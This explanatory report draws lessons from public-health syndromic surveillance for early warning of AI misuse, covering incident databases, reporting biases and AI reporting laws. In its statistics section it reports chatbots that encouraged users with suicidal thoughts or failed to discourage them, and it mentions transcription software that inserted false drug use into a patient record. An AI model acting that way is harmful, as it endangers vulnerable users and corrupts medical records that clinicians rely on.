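# Early-warning surveillance for AI-enabled harms: lessons from public health

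## What is early-warning surveillance, and what would it watch for in AI misuse?

Early-warning surveillance is watching quick, unconfirmed data for signs of a harm before anyone has identified it. Health departments use it to notice outbreaks from patients' symptoms while laboratories are still looking for the germ. AI misuse, meaning the deliberate use of an AI system to harm others, poses a similar problem because a new kind of fraud or intrusion may hurt many people before it appears in any official count.

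In public health, early-warning surveillance can detect a rise in illness before anyone knows the cause, as it did in New York City in 2004. On 16 and 17 February, emergency departments there recorded 1,803 cases of vomiting when the city's health department expected 1,487, and 942 cases of diarrhoea when it expected 729. Balter, Weiss and colleagues report in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* that the department sent 20 specimen kits to five clinics and got specimens back from ten children. A state laboratory tested five of the specimens for viruses and found norovirus, a common stomach virus, in four. The results arrived on 24 March, five weeks after the rise.

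*New York City Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, by Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues, describes the daily routine. Each hospital sent a file of the previous day's visits, with every patient's age, sex, home postcode and "chief complaint", a short phrase giving the reason for the visit. A program searched those phrases for key words and sorted the visits into vomiting, diarrhoea, fever, respiratory illness or other. Analysts usually had results before noon, and if they found an unusual cluster, staff telephoned the hospitals concerned the same day. The department's direct costs for running this and the city's related systems were about $150,000 a year.

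The same question arises with fraud. Suppose a bank normally takes 40 calls a week from customers who sent money after a supposed relative phoned in distress, and one week it takes 60. The criminals may have used software that imitates a person's voice from a short recording, or they may have relied on panic and a bad phone line, as such criminals did before the software existed. Weeks later, police might establish which by analyzing the calls, if anyone recorded them. The customers' accounts correspond to the vomiting, and the analysis corresponds to the stool test. Can the bank, or an agency that sees many banks' figures, learn anything useful from the 60 calls before the analysis exists? Specimens can be missing in disease surveillance too. In New York, most patients had gone home by the time a rise appeared in the data.

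### From a complaint to a warning

Surveillance has a narrower meaning in public health than in ordinary speech. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems* (German, Lee and colleagues) defines it as the continuing, systematic collection, analysis, interpretation and dissemination of data about a health-related event, to guide action that reduces illness and death. A chart that could not inform any action is therefore not surveillance, even if its data are good.

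Syndromic surveillance is the branch of surveillance that involves monitoring early, unconfirmed health data (symptoms, calls, visits) for unusual rises before diagnoses are available. It is now routine. According to CDC's *About NSSP*, 85 per cent of American emergency departments send data to the US national programme, often within 24 hours of a visit. England's system uses helpline calls, consultations with family doctors in and out of hours, and emergency attendances. Each of these is a data stream, a regularly updated source of counts or reports that a surveillance system uses.

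A leading indicator is a measure that tends to move before people widely recognise or count the harm. Many people with an upset stomach visit a pharmacy before a doctor, if they see a doctor at all. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a review by Getsova and Rangelova (2026), cites rises in sales of antidiarrhoeal and rehydration products about two weeks before clinically confirmed outbreaks. The lead depends on local habits. The same review mentions a Japanese study in which pharmacy data added little to the tracking of influenza, probably because of how patients there consult doctors and obtain medicines. A leading indicator for voice-clone fraud might be the number of suspicious transfers that banks stop, since a stopped transfer produces no loss and perhaps no complaint. Investigators would need to check whether this number leads in each country, and probably at each bank.

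Surveillance needs a case definition, a written rule for deciding whether a report counts as an instance of the harm. In public health, the definition can combine symptoms, laboratory results, and facts about person, place and time, and it often has grades such as possible, probable and confirmed. A case of voice-clone fraud could be possible if a caller posed as a relative and asked for money, probable if the victim recognised the voice and the relative denies having called, and confirmed if an analyst has found the audio to be synthetic. Including possible cases would produce figures sooner than counting only confirmed ones, but many of those cases would be fraud that didn't involve voice cloning.

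Even a good case definition can miss cases if staff enter the wrong information. In *Field Investigations of Emergency Department Syndromic Surveillance Signals*, Steiner-Sichel, Greenko and colleagues investigated why New York's system had missed a group of nursing-home residents with a stomach illness in December 2002. The hospital had entered the ambulance service's call categories, such as "sick" and "unconscious", instead of the patients' own complaints, so the program found no stomach complaints to count. A bank that files every scam loss under "customer-authorised transfer" would create the same gap.

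New York's baseline for February 2004 was 1,487 cases. A baseline is the count expected in a period if nothing unusual is happening. For citywide data, the department calculated the ratio of visits for one syndrome to visits for non-infectious reasons over the previous one to three days, and compared it with the ratio over a 14-day baseline. Using a ratio kept a generally busy day in emergency departments from looking like an outbreak. If a rise in the ratio would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred, the program raised an alarm, which is a statistical flag that a count has left its expected range, before any human has judged it. The department chose that threshold partly to keep the number of investigations manageable.

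A warning is a message that people send to decision-makers after examining an alarm. Very few alarms lead to a warning. Colón-González, Lake and colleagues note in *A methodological framework for the evaluation of syndromic surveillance systems* (2018) that in England only about 0.8 per cent of statistical exceedances lead to public-health action.

Health officials can issue a warning before they know what is making people ill. When a blackout hit New York on 14 August 2003, emergency visits for diarrhoea rose, and by 17 August the health department had asked doctors to tell patients to throw away perishable food. Officials said at the time that they did not know the specific cause (UPI, 2003). In *Investigation of Diarrheal Illness Detected Through Syndromic Surveillance After a Massive Blackout*, Marx, Rodriguez and colleagues later compared patients who had diarrhoea with patients who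 had come in for other reasons. Among teenagers and adults, the odds of having eaten seafood after the blackout were 4.8 times as high in the diarrhoea group, and the odds of having eaten meat were 2.7 times as high. The seafood estimate is imprecise (its 95 per cent interval runs from 1.6 to 14.1), and nobody identified a microbe. But it was reasonable to give the advice early, because it placed little burden on patients and would have been sensible even if food had not caused the illness. Freezing thousands of bank transfers on similar evidence would be harder to justify, because a mistake would do more harm.

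### What a count of reports is made of

Suppose the bank's 60 calls become 80 the next month. It is tempting to conclude that the fraud has become more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes at least three things together: how much the technology is in use, how often use leads to harm, and how readily people notice and report the harm. They call the amount of use exposure, meaning the opportunity for harm, which an analyst might measure in miles driven, conversations held or people targeted. The three can be written as a product:

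**expected reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × probability that a harm is reported**

A million scam calls are a million opportunities for harm. If one call in a thousand succeeds, there are 1,000 victims, and if one victim in ten complains, the expected number of reports is about 100. Actual counts will vary around that figure, and duplicate reports and reports of scams that never happened will add to them.

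The table uses invented numbers. All three versions of the second year show reports doubling.

| | Cloned-voice calls | Victims per 1,000 calls | Victims | Share who report | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Year 2, if everything shifts | 2,000,000 | 0.8 | 1,600 | 12.5% | 200 |
| Year 2, if only publicity grows | 1,000,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
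| Year 2, if only the calls improve | 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |

If all three factors change, exposure doubles, reporting rises by a quarter, and each call becomes a fifth less harmful, perhaps because people have learned to hang up and ring back. Reports then double, since 2 × 0.8 × 1.25 = 2. There are still 600 more victims than in the first year, so the fall in harm per call is no reason to relax. If only publicity has grown, the fraud itself has not changed. An official who sees only the 200 reports cannot tell which of these has happened, and the right response differs in each case. Methods for separating the factors exist, but all of them need information from outside the count.

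Mengesha and colleagues give a real example of the pattern in a different kind of harm. They estimated how many conversations US users had with chatbots while seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. The conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with bad responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with bad responses therefore fell from about 60 per cent to about 33 per cent, while their number grew by two thirds. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, went from two to twelve, so someone reading only the database would have seen a sixfold rise.

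That estimate is less reliable than it looks, because Mengesha and colleagues had no count of bad responses. They multiplied the number of conversations by failure rates derived from tests that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had published of its own models, and they assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved similarly. The fall in harm per conversation was an assumption about the models, so it is not independent evidence that users fared better. They rate their confidence as medium, and in their simulation the chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell was only about 59 per cent.

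### Noticing, tracking and reassuring

Colón-González and colleagues list three separate services that surveillance can provide in health, which are early warning of a threat, "situational awareness" of an outbreak's size, spread and tempo, and reassurance that no large outbreak is under way. People who ask for "an early-warning system" may want any of the three, and a system built for one can be poor at another.

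Surveillance needs broad categories to detect something new. New York's program sorted visits under "vomiting" rather than by virus, so even a germ that nobody had described could have raised the count. The equivalent for fraud would be to track all losses in which a customer was persuaded to send money, because a count of "voice-clone fraud" would miss a trick that nobody has named yet. Investigators would then look into any change in the total or the pattern.

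Tracking a known harm calls for nearly the opposite approach. The case definition must be strict and stay the same from month to month, and there must be some measure of exposure, or the trend cannot be interpreted. The framework that Mengesha and colleagues propose suits this kind of tracking, and they say explicitly that it will not identify new mechanisms of harm.

Health departments have found reassurance valuable, though it sounds like the least of the three. In March 2003, days after the World Health Organization's global alert about the pneumonia later named SARS, New York's system raised citywide alarms for fever and respiratory illness. It also flagged a cluster of fever cases at two hospitals in a mainly Asian neighbourhood, with 23 patients where 7.4 were expected. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues report that a health department doctor tried to telephone 16 patients and interviewed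 five, all of whom were improving. Staff went to the hospital with most of the cases, read 16 medical records and asked about travel to Asia. They found no sign of SARS, and the rise did not last. The cause of the cluster remains unknown. Steiner-Sichel and colleagues judge that the absence of a sustained rise is usually more reassuring than an immediate investigation.

An absence of reports is reassuring only if a real event would probably have produced one, which depends on how likely victims are to report. If each victim independently has a chance *p* of filing a report, the chance that *N* victims produce no reports is (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is 10 per cent, 30 or more victims would have less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no reports in a month. If *p* is 1 per cent, it would take about 300 victims to make a month without reports that unlikely. For many kinds of AI misuse nobody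 knows *p* even roughly, so an empty database is weak evidence that little harm has occurred.

### Which harms, and which data

The main concern here is deliberate misuse, such as fraud, breaking into computer systems and making abuse imagery. It is also the hardest kind of harm to measure. Mengesha and colleagues' method assumes that risk builds up through recorded deployment and use, but attackers don't disclose what they do, and failed attacks go unreported. When the researchers tried it on cyberattacks and on deepfake scams (fraud using fabricated video or audio of a real person), the evidence did not support any classification. They could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a proxy for the number of people targeted, and they call that denominator weak. Accidents and chatbot harms often have better data. For example, companies report vehicle crashes, which analysts can compare with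 miles driven. These cases are useful for testing a method even when nobody intended the harm, though a method that works on crashes may still fail against people who are trying to stay hidden.

There are three kinds of data. Incident reports describe events in which someone alleges that an AI system contributed to harm or near harm, and public databases compile them mainly from the news. Platform signals are the records that AI companies and online services keep of activity on their own systems, such as suspended accounts and refused requests. Fraud and crime statistics count the complaints and losses that victims report to banks, police and consumer agencies. A single scam using an AI-generated voice could appear in all three, first on the platform where the criminal prepares the voice, then at the bank from which the money leaves, and much later, if a journalist covers it, in an incident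 database.

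## How well has syndromic surveillance worked in public health?

Health departments have used syndromic surveillance, which relies on quick, unconfirmed data, for about thirty years, with mixed results. It tracks large epidemics well, sometimes weeks ahead of laboratory reports. It has rarely given the first notice of a local outbreak, although early warning was the main reason governments paid for it.

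Syndromic surveillance owes much to a 1993 outbreak in Milwaukee, when the parasite *Cryptosporidium* got into the water supply and made more than 400,000 people ill. Stoto writes in an essay for *Issues in Science and Technology* that sales of antidiarrhoeal medicine had more than tripled weeks before health officials knew of the outbreak. New York does not filter its water, and in 1995 its health department began monitoring pharmacy sales, nursing homes and laboratory stool tests for signs of a similar outbreak. It added ambulance calls in 1998.

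After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax attacks that followed, this local precaution became a national programme. Anthrax and plague both begin with vague symptoms, so planners hoped that a rise in ordinary-looking complaints would reveal a covert release before any doctor diagnosed a case. In 2003, SARS added the fear of a new natural infection. The proposed US federal budget for 2005 included more than $100 million for BioSense, CDC's national system. By 2007–08, 43 of the 52 state, territorial and local health departments that replied to the survey *Syndromic Surveillance Practice in the United States* were running syndromic surveillance, though few people had yet checked whether it worked.

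### New York's alarms and New York's outbreaks

Between November 2001 and August 2004, New York's emergency-department system raised 236 alarms for vomiting or diarrhoea, 98 of them citywide and 138 for a particular hospital or postcode. Over the same months, the health department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness that it had heard about in other ways. Balter and colleagues compared the two lists and found that the system had detected none of the 49 outbreaks, and that none of the 138 local alarms had led staff to an outbreak.

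Most of the people who fell ill never appeared in the data. In 36 of the outbreaks, few or none of them went to an emergency department, and in two more, a large share were visitors who had left the city before they fell ill. In the other 11, patients went to New York emergency departments, but some chose hospitals that did not send data, and some came in over several days or weeks. Others arrived as a group, and staff logged them under a phrase such as "school incident", which the program could not sort into a syndrome.

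One of the missed outbreaks made about 150 children ill at a grade school. Sixty-five of them went to a single emergency department, which was outside the system, and a doctor there reported the outbreak the same day. Balter and colleagues later obtained the hospital's records and ran the usual analysis on them. It raised a local alarm for six diarrhoea cases from the school's postcode, where 0.2 were expected, but excesses of that size were so common that staff would probably have ignored it. The alarm was weak partly because the program counted vomiting and diarrhoea separately and combined all ages. An analysis of children aged 5 to 17 produced stronger alarms that lasted into the next day, but nobody could have known beforehand that the next outbreak would be in a school. When the researchers simulated routine analysis of four age groups and three combinations of symptoms, it added 296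 alarms a year to the roughly 86 that staff already handled.

Detecting none of the 49 outbreaks is a poor result, even allowing for chance. If those outbreaks were typical, a system that caught 6 per cent of outbreaks would miss all 49 about one time in twenty. The 138 local alarms are harder to interpret, because some may have been real outbreaks that nobody managed to confirm. Staff had documented only 20 of the 236 investigations in writing, medical charts contained little about what patients had eaten or whom they had met, and few patients gave specimens.

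The citywide alarms had a better record. About three quarters of them came during the yearly seasons of two stomach viruses, norovirus and rotavirus. But the system did not always detect outbreaks first. In November 2002 the department alerted doctors after two weeks of citywide alarms, but laboratories had already found a virus of the norovirus family in specimens that patients gave in October, before the first alarm. The evidence for early warning is stronger for influenza. Heffernan and colleagues report that ambulance calls revealed widespread epidemics two to three weeks before traditional surveillance did.

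### The English evaluation

Balter and colleagues could study only outbreaks that had occurred in New York, whereas Colón-González and colleagues simulated outbreaks, which let them vary the size, location and season.

They started with a model that calculates how many people fall ill each day, given how contagious a disease is and how long it lasts. In one scenario a new strain of influenza spread across England. In the other, *Cryptosporidium* contaminated a local water supply for three days. The researchers then estimated how many of the sick would appear in each of England's four data streams (the NHS 111 helpline, family doctors in and out of office hours, and emergency departments). They added these cases to baselines derived from real historical counts, with random variation, and ran the detection program that England uses every day. With outbreaks starting at different times throughout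 the year, this came to about 70 million simulated series. (A later section, "How should a working system be built and tested?", takes up the same kind of test for AI data.)

The small share of sick people who become recorded cases explains much of what the study found. On its central estimates, 10 per cent of people with influenza saw a family doctor in office hours, the surveillance system covered 64 per cent of such visits, and doctors recorded 6 per cent of those cases as "influenza-like illness". Of 10,000 people with influenza, 38 would therefore appear in the data (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.64 × 0.06). The same calculation for emergency departments gives 0.4 cases, because fewer than 1 per cent of patients went there and the system covered only 7 per cent of attendances.

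With so many series, some alarms would occur by chance, so the researchers counted an outbreak as detected only if the program raised alarms on at least three consecutive days. They dated the detection from the first of those days. Under this rule, every data stream detected all three sizes of influenza epidemic, but at very different speeds. The table gives the median number of days from the start of the epidemic to detection and, in brackets, how many people had symptoms by then. The three epidemics differ in how many people each early case infects on average.

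| Data stream | Slow epidemic (1.57 infections per case) | Medium (2.25) | Fast (2.93) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctors, office hours | 102 days (9,400) | 61 days (12,600) | 47 days (14,200) |
| NHS 111 helpline | 140 days (72,000) | 79 days (79,600) | 58 days (84,000) |
| Family doctors, out of hours | 146 days (53,400) | 81 days (59,500) | 59 days (63,300) |
| Emergency departments | 158 days (105,600) | 87 days (110,900) | 64 days (115,000) |

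Forty-seven days is less slow than it sounds, because the count starts when about five infected travellers a day are entering the country, and 14,200 people is a small part of England's population. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of 25 to 73 days. The program detected faster epidemics sooner, but more people were ill by then. In the office-hours data, a fast epidemic took 40 days to detect if it began in July and 47 if it began in November, when more people have coughs and fevers anyway.

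The waterborne outbreaks were much harder to detect. If about 8,500 people a day drank the contaminated water, family-doctor data revealed the outbreak within three or four days, when 1,400 to 2,400 people had symptoms. If about 850 a day drank it, the best data stream detected 18 per cent of outbreaks in a large metropolitan area and a little over 60 per cent in two mainly rural ones. An even chance of detection required 700 to 1,300 people to be ill, depending on the place, and the alarm then took 18 to 21 days. Colón-González and colleagues doubt that an alarm this late would be much use, and conclude that the system is unlikely to detect outbreaks with fewer than 1,000 symptomatic people.

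Wider coverage would improve detection for only some data sources. In one of the rural areas, the system covered only 7 per cent of out-of-hours visits to family doctors. Raising that to 100 per cent increased the chance of detecting a small outbreak from 5 to 93 per cent. Emergency department data revealed none of the three sizes of waterborne outbreak, even with complete coverage, because hardly anyone with this illness goes to an emergency department. At the actual coverage, between 85,000 and 493,000 people would have had to fall ill for these data to give a 50 per cent chance of detecting the outbreak. An agency that collected fraud figures from every bank in a country would have the same problem if most victims never told their bank.

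The study is weak at the same point, because the share of sick people who consult each service is not well known. The researchers say this may be their largest source of uncertainty. They also tested only whether the program would raise an alarm, not what staff would do about it.

In practice, English staff examine every alarm on working days instead of waiting for three in a row, which could bring a warning forward by two days. Colón-González and colleagues mention only as background that 0.8 per cent of alarms end in public-health action, and they do not give the counts behind the figure. The other 99.2 per cent are not necessarily false, because an alarm can reflect a real rise in illness that requires no new action, such as the start of the influenza season.

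### Hospital admissions, ambulance calls and news reports

Syndromic surveillance is more likely to work for severe illness, because the patients end up in hospital. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* (van den Wijngaard, van Asten and colleagues, 2010) used 290,762 Dutch hospital admissions from 1999 to 2006 to test whether it could find local outbreaks without too many false alarms. A program searched these records week by week for neighbouring postcodes with more cases than expected. It found 35 clusters, or about five a year, few enough that a health department could reasonably investigate them.

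Two of the 35 clusters were known outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia. One, in 1999, affected 188 people who had visited a flower show, and the other, in 2006, affected 30 people in Amsterdam. A daily version of the analysis would have detected the first outbreak two days before the authorities alerted doctors and the second three days after the alert. Of the other clusters, 21 coincided with local influenza or a similar seasonal virus, and one came from a registration error that entered a single patient under 28 identities. The remaining 11 have no known cause.

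This is the most encouraging result for local detection. It differs from New York's because 167 of the 188 flower-show patients went into hospital, while hardly anyone did in most of New York's stomach outbreaks. But the test covered only two outbreaks. The researchers also treated diagnoses recorded by the time of discharge as if staff had known them on the day of admission, when a live system would have had rougher information.

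Ambulance and emergency-call data are available quickly but imprecise. *Utility of emergency call centre, dispatch and ambulance data for syndromic surveillance* (Duijster, Doreleijers and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 44 studies and systems and found only two studies that had measured accuracy. One tested the call types that New York used to track influenza-like illness. These call types picked up 58 per cent of patients with the illness (the sensitivity), but only 22 per cent of the calls they included were for patients who had it (the positive predictive value).

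In the second study, which covered influenza in Europe, sensitivity was 71.4 per cent for emergency calls and 60.0 per cent for ambulance records. Specificity, the share of uneventful periods in which a system raises no alarm, was 76.3 per cent for the calls and 100 per cent for the ambulance records.

New York's calls revealed influenza epidemics two to three weeks early despite being so inaccurate, probably because irrelevant calls do little to obscure a rise in the citywide total if about the same number come in every day. They make it much harder to detect a few extra cases in one neighbourhood. Averages across studies hide this kind of difference. Getsova and Rangelova put the average sensitivity of emergency-department data at 47 per cent and the specificity at 92 per cent, but one of the evaluations they list found a sensitivity of 100 per cent for seasonal influenza and zero for seasonal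 adenovirus, another common infection.

News reports are the closest health equivalent of AI incident databases, and they have given poor early warning. HealthMap gathers reports of disease from news sites, expert mailing lists and official notices, and the World Health Organization's EIOS (Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources) combines several such systems. *Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Ganser, Thiébaut and Buckeridge, 2022) compared the weekly number of influenza reports in each with laboratory counts from 24 countries. Of 238 influenza outbreaks, 175 were matched by a rise in reports at some point, but only 22 (9 per cent of the total) were matched within two weeks of the start. In 15 countries, the typical EIOS alarm came when the outbreak was more than half over.

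The test was somewhat unfair to both systems. Ganser and colleagues used only the number of reports, while analysts who work with these systems also read them. Seasonal influenza is also not very newsworthy, and earlier studies credit news-based systems with finding dengue and Ebola outbreaks before official bodies did. Journalists might likewise report a bizarre new scam quickly. A simple count of articles is still a poor guide to when a familiar harm began to rise, and gaps in language coverage make it worse. HealthMap did not search for news in the official language in 12 of the 24 countries, and it collected few reports there.

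### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used search queries to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for influenza-like illness. CDC published the same figure from doctors' reports, but about two weeks late. Google's engineers chose the queries by testing 50 million candidates against 1,152 data points from CDC. With that many candidates, some were bound to match by chance, and the engineers had to discard queries about high-school basketball, which has the same season as influenza. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) calls the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". That version completely missed the 2009 influenza pandemic, which did not follow the usual season.

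Google revised the model that year, and it began to overestimate instead. From August 2011 to September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the 2012–13 season they reached more than double CDC's figure. A projection from CDC's own old data would have had a smaller average error, 0.311 percentage points against Google's 0.486. A model that combined the two sources did best, at 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information, but Google had stopped checking them closely enough against CDC's slower count.

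Lazer and colleagues suspect that Google's improvements to its search engine helped cause the errors. In 2011 the company said it had begun to suggest related searches, and in 2012 it said it was offering possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Either change could have increased searches about influenza even if the number of cases had not risen. This remains an inference, since Google never published the full list of queries it used. The usual explanation was that news of a bad influenza season had frightened healthy people into searching. Lazer and colleagues think this may have played a part but cannot account for two years of overestimates.

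AI companies change their products at least as often, so a count of suspicious requests on an AI service could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to crime. Lazer and colleagues add that people may try to manipulate a data source once they know someone is watching it. They saw no sign of this in influenza searches, where nobody had much to gain, but fraudsters would have a clear motive.

### First detection or tracking?

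Defenders of syndromic surveillance reply that it has been most useful for tracking known events and providing reassurance, and that first detection is the wrong test. *Situational Uses of Syndromic Surveillance* (Buehler, Whitney and colleagues, 2009) collects cases in which American health departments used it, for example after natural disasters or when an air sensor picked up a possible pathogen. The data usually supplemented other sources, giving officials a fuller or more timely picture. Despite their criticism, Balter and colleagues say that the New York system gave reassurance during the anthrax attacks of 2001 and the Republican convention of 2004.

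There is some good evidence that syndromic surveillance can detect outbreaks early. Santos-Silva, Florentino and colleagues (2025), in *Primary health care data-based early warning system for dengue outbreaks*, applied a simple alarm rule to visits at public clinics in all 5,570 Brazilian municipalities. The rule flagged 48.5 per cent of dengue outbreaks before the existing system did, and 68.4 per cent under a stricter definition of an outbreak. These warnings came up to four weeks earlier. But only a little over a third of all the rule's warnings matched an outbreak.

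The benchmark also made early detection easier. Brazil's existing system recognises an outbreak only once the cases reported over eight weeks pass a fixed share of the population, and by then the disease has been spreading for a while. The stricter definition requires three times as many cases, which takes longer still and probably explains much of the jump from 48.5 to 68.4 per cent. The clinics' data were useful because the existing system was slow. Official statistics on many kinds of AI misuse are even slower, if they exist at all, so early data could be useful there even if they would add little where a good laboratory network exists.

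Stoto describes another favourable test, in which four research teams ran their programs on data containing 15 natural outbreaks from five American metropolitan areas. With thresholds that allowed a false alarm every two to six weeks, each team's best program found all eight respiratory outbreaks, and the teams typically found six of the seven stomach outbreaks within three days of onset. But a separate panel had picked these outbreaks from the same kind of data, so they were large enough to be visible in it. New York's 49 outbreaks were a harder and more realistic test because they were identified from outside the data.

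Syndromic surveillance has tracked influenza and the winter stomach viruses well, but it is less clear whether it has prevented much illness. Balter and colleagues call the benefit uncertain, since for norovirus a health department can do little except tell schools and nurseries about hand-washing and keeping sick children at home. Tracking can also be difficult, even for a well-known disease with an enormous amount of data. Google Flu Trends had both, and its estimates were still wrong for two years.

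The defenders' weakest claim is that the absence of an alarm is reassuring, at least when they make it without limits. New York had 49 outbreaks that its system showed no sign of. In England, tens of thousands of people could be ill from contaminated water on a day when emergency departments looked normal. The absence of an alarm can rule out only a large, citywide excess of people sick enough to go to hospital. That was worth knowing during the anthrax scare, but officials could not have concluded from it that no attack had taken place.

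Nobody has been able to test these systems on a large biological attack, the event they were built to detect, because such attacks are so rare. Stoto doubts they would help much. In one simulation, there was only about an even chance of an alarm when a single hospital saw nine extra patients with influenza-like symptoms over two days, three times the usual number. With many more patients, doctors would notice the outbreak without a computer. He suggests that the gap between a barely detectable outbreak and an obvious one may be small. The gap could be wider for fraud. An emergency doctor who sees 65 children from one school in a day will notice the cluster, but nobody is in that position when victims are spread across hundreds of banks.

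Syndromic surveillance still depends heavily on people. Henning (2004) cautioned in *What is Syndromic Surveillance?* that the new systems could not replace doctors' reports of unusual cases. Buehler and colleagues found that health departments' use of the data depended on long-standing contacts with hospital staff. State and local epidemiologists generally preferred systems they had developed themselves to BioSense, which they knew less well. State officials found BioSense most useful when CDC staff sent analyses and reports along with the data.

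## What can AI incident reports reveal?

AI incident reports can show how a new harm works, but they are a poor way to notice that it has begun to spread. The two main public collections draw mostly on the news, so they tend to record a harm after police, a court or a journalist has identified it. Governments have begun to require reports from AI companies, but few events are serious enough to qualify, and the reports are not normally public.

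An AI incident report exists only if somebody decides that an event is worth reporting and that AI was involved. Both decisions are hardest early on, when the harm is unfamiliar. New York's health department, by contrast, received a record of every emergency visit at the hospitals in its system, whether or not anyone thought the visit unusual.

### How the two public collections work

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers and human editors. Volunteers submit reports of events, usually news articles. Editors then decide whether each event counts as an AI incident and group reports of the same event under one incident number. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database. By September the incident numbers had reached 1,697, though these are identifiers and not a count.

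A small group of people supplies most of this material. By spring 2026, 123 named contributors had sent 84 per cent of the 5,866 submissions, or about 40 each. Most of them submit what they happen to read, although some use keyword alerts or search for stories in other languages. If a few of the busiest contributors lost interest, the number of new incidents reported could fall even if the harm did not change.

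Of five recent entries on the front page of the AI Incident Database in September 2026, two concern American police officers who used licence-plate readers to track partners or former partners. The other three involve a man accused of making sexual images of a former neighbour, a knife attack on three children in Zürich that the attacker had reportedly planned with ChatGPT, and medical transcription software that added false drug use to a patient's record. Four of the five are deliberate misuse, and all four of these reports are about an arrest or a court case. The Zürich attack took place in 2024, and one of the police officers was already under arrest in 2022. Five entries are a tiny sample, but they suggest that misuse usually reaches the database through an arrest or a court case, sometimes years later.

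The other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Software does nearly all the work, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains:

1. A commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day.
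2. A small language model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm has occurred, hazards, where harm could plausibly follow, and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from prominent outlets.
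5. A program finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

In spring 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. It is much faster than the volunteers because it runs daily on events that are one to four days old. But the four-day window creates duplicates. The OECD warns that the monitor is likely to count an article published after the window as a separate event, and coverage of a serious case can continue for years through lawsuits, trials and retrospectives.

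The OECD also replaced its older machine-learning techniques with language models in November 2024, and it has been reclassifying earlier entries the same way. Until it finishes, a chart that spans that date partly reflects the change in method.

### Duplicates and composite stories

Mengesha and colleagues searched both collections for cases for their study of chatbots and self-harm. The OECD monitor contained eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composite stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A composite story describes a pattern instead of a single event, such as a newspaper article about a professional body's warning about chatbots.

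The AI Incident Database had fewer duplicates, but its twelve matches for 2025 still mixed different kinds of entry: six concerned individual people, three described safety tests in which the testers had provoked the bad response themselves, and three were composites. One composite came from OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The researchers estimated that the twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the composites.

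Counting only individual people, cases tripled in both collections, from one to three in one and from two to six in the other. That rise is smaller than either raw count suggests, and the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

An analyst who wants to count individual incidents has to remove composite entries, which group separate cases together. But these entries may be more interesting for early warning, because someone has already noticed that the cases resemble one another. For example, a warning from psychologists about a type of chatbot is closer to what a surveillance system should produce than any single case is.

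### Which harms get in

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to enter a database. Someone must detect the harm and recognise that AI was involved. A record must exist and reach a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. Losses compound across the stages. For example, if half of the events reaching each stage passed it (a hypothetical figure), only one in 64 would be recorded.

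The events most likely to be reported are sudden, dramatic and clearly connected to AI, such as a fatal self-driving car crash, and have an English-speaking victim who is willing to talk. A credit-scoring program that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press may never be reported. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database. It rates incidents one at a time, so it also misses harm that builds up over many events.

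The second stage is particularly difficult for voice-clone fraud because a victim may never find out whether the voice was synthetic. Most cases probably look like ordinary fraud to everyone who handles them. The few that reach a database are likely to involve a recording, a large loss or a victim who interested a journalist.

Studying shares of coverage instead of totals is a partial remedy, because it removes the effect of general growth in news about AI. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD analysis, sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks which are growing or shrinking relative to the others. But a theme's share can also fall because journalists have turned their attention to something else, even while the number of victims rises.

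### What governments require

Reports from AI companies could avoid some of these problems, since a company may know about an event long before a newspaper does. The EU and several American states require some reports.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which is already investigating one such case. Providers and deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must report to national authorities instead. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the reports prompt individual investigations, but no authority has to combine or publish them.

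In the United States, most of the binding rules come from the states. The table below gives the deadlines in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, drawn from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It has the same 72-hour limit as New York's law and essentially the same definition of an incident.

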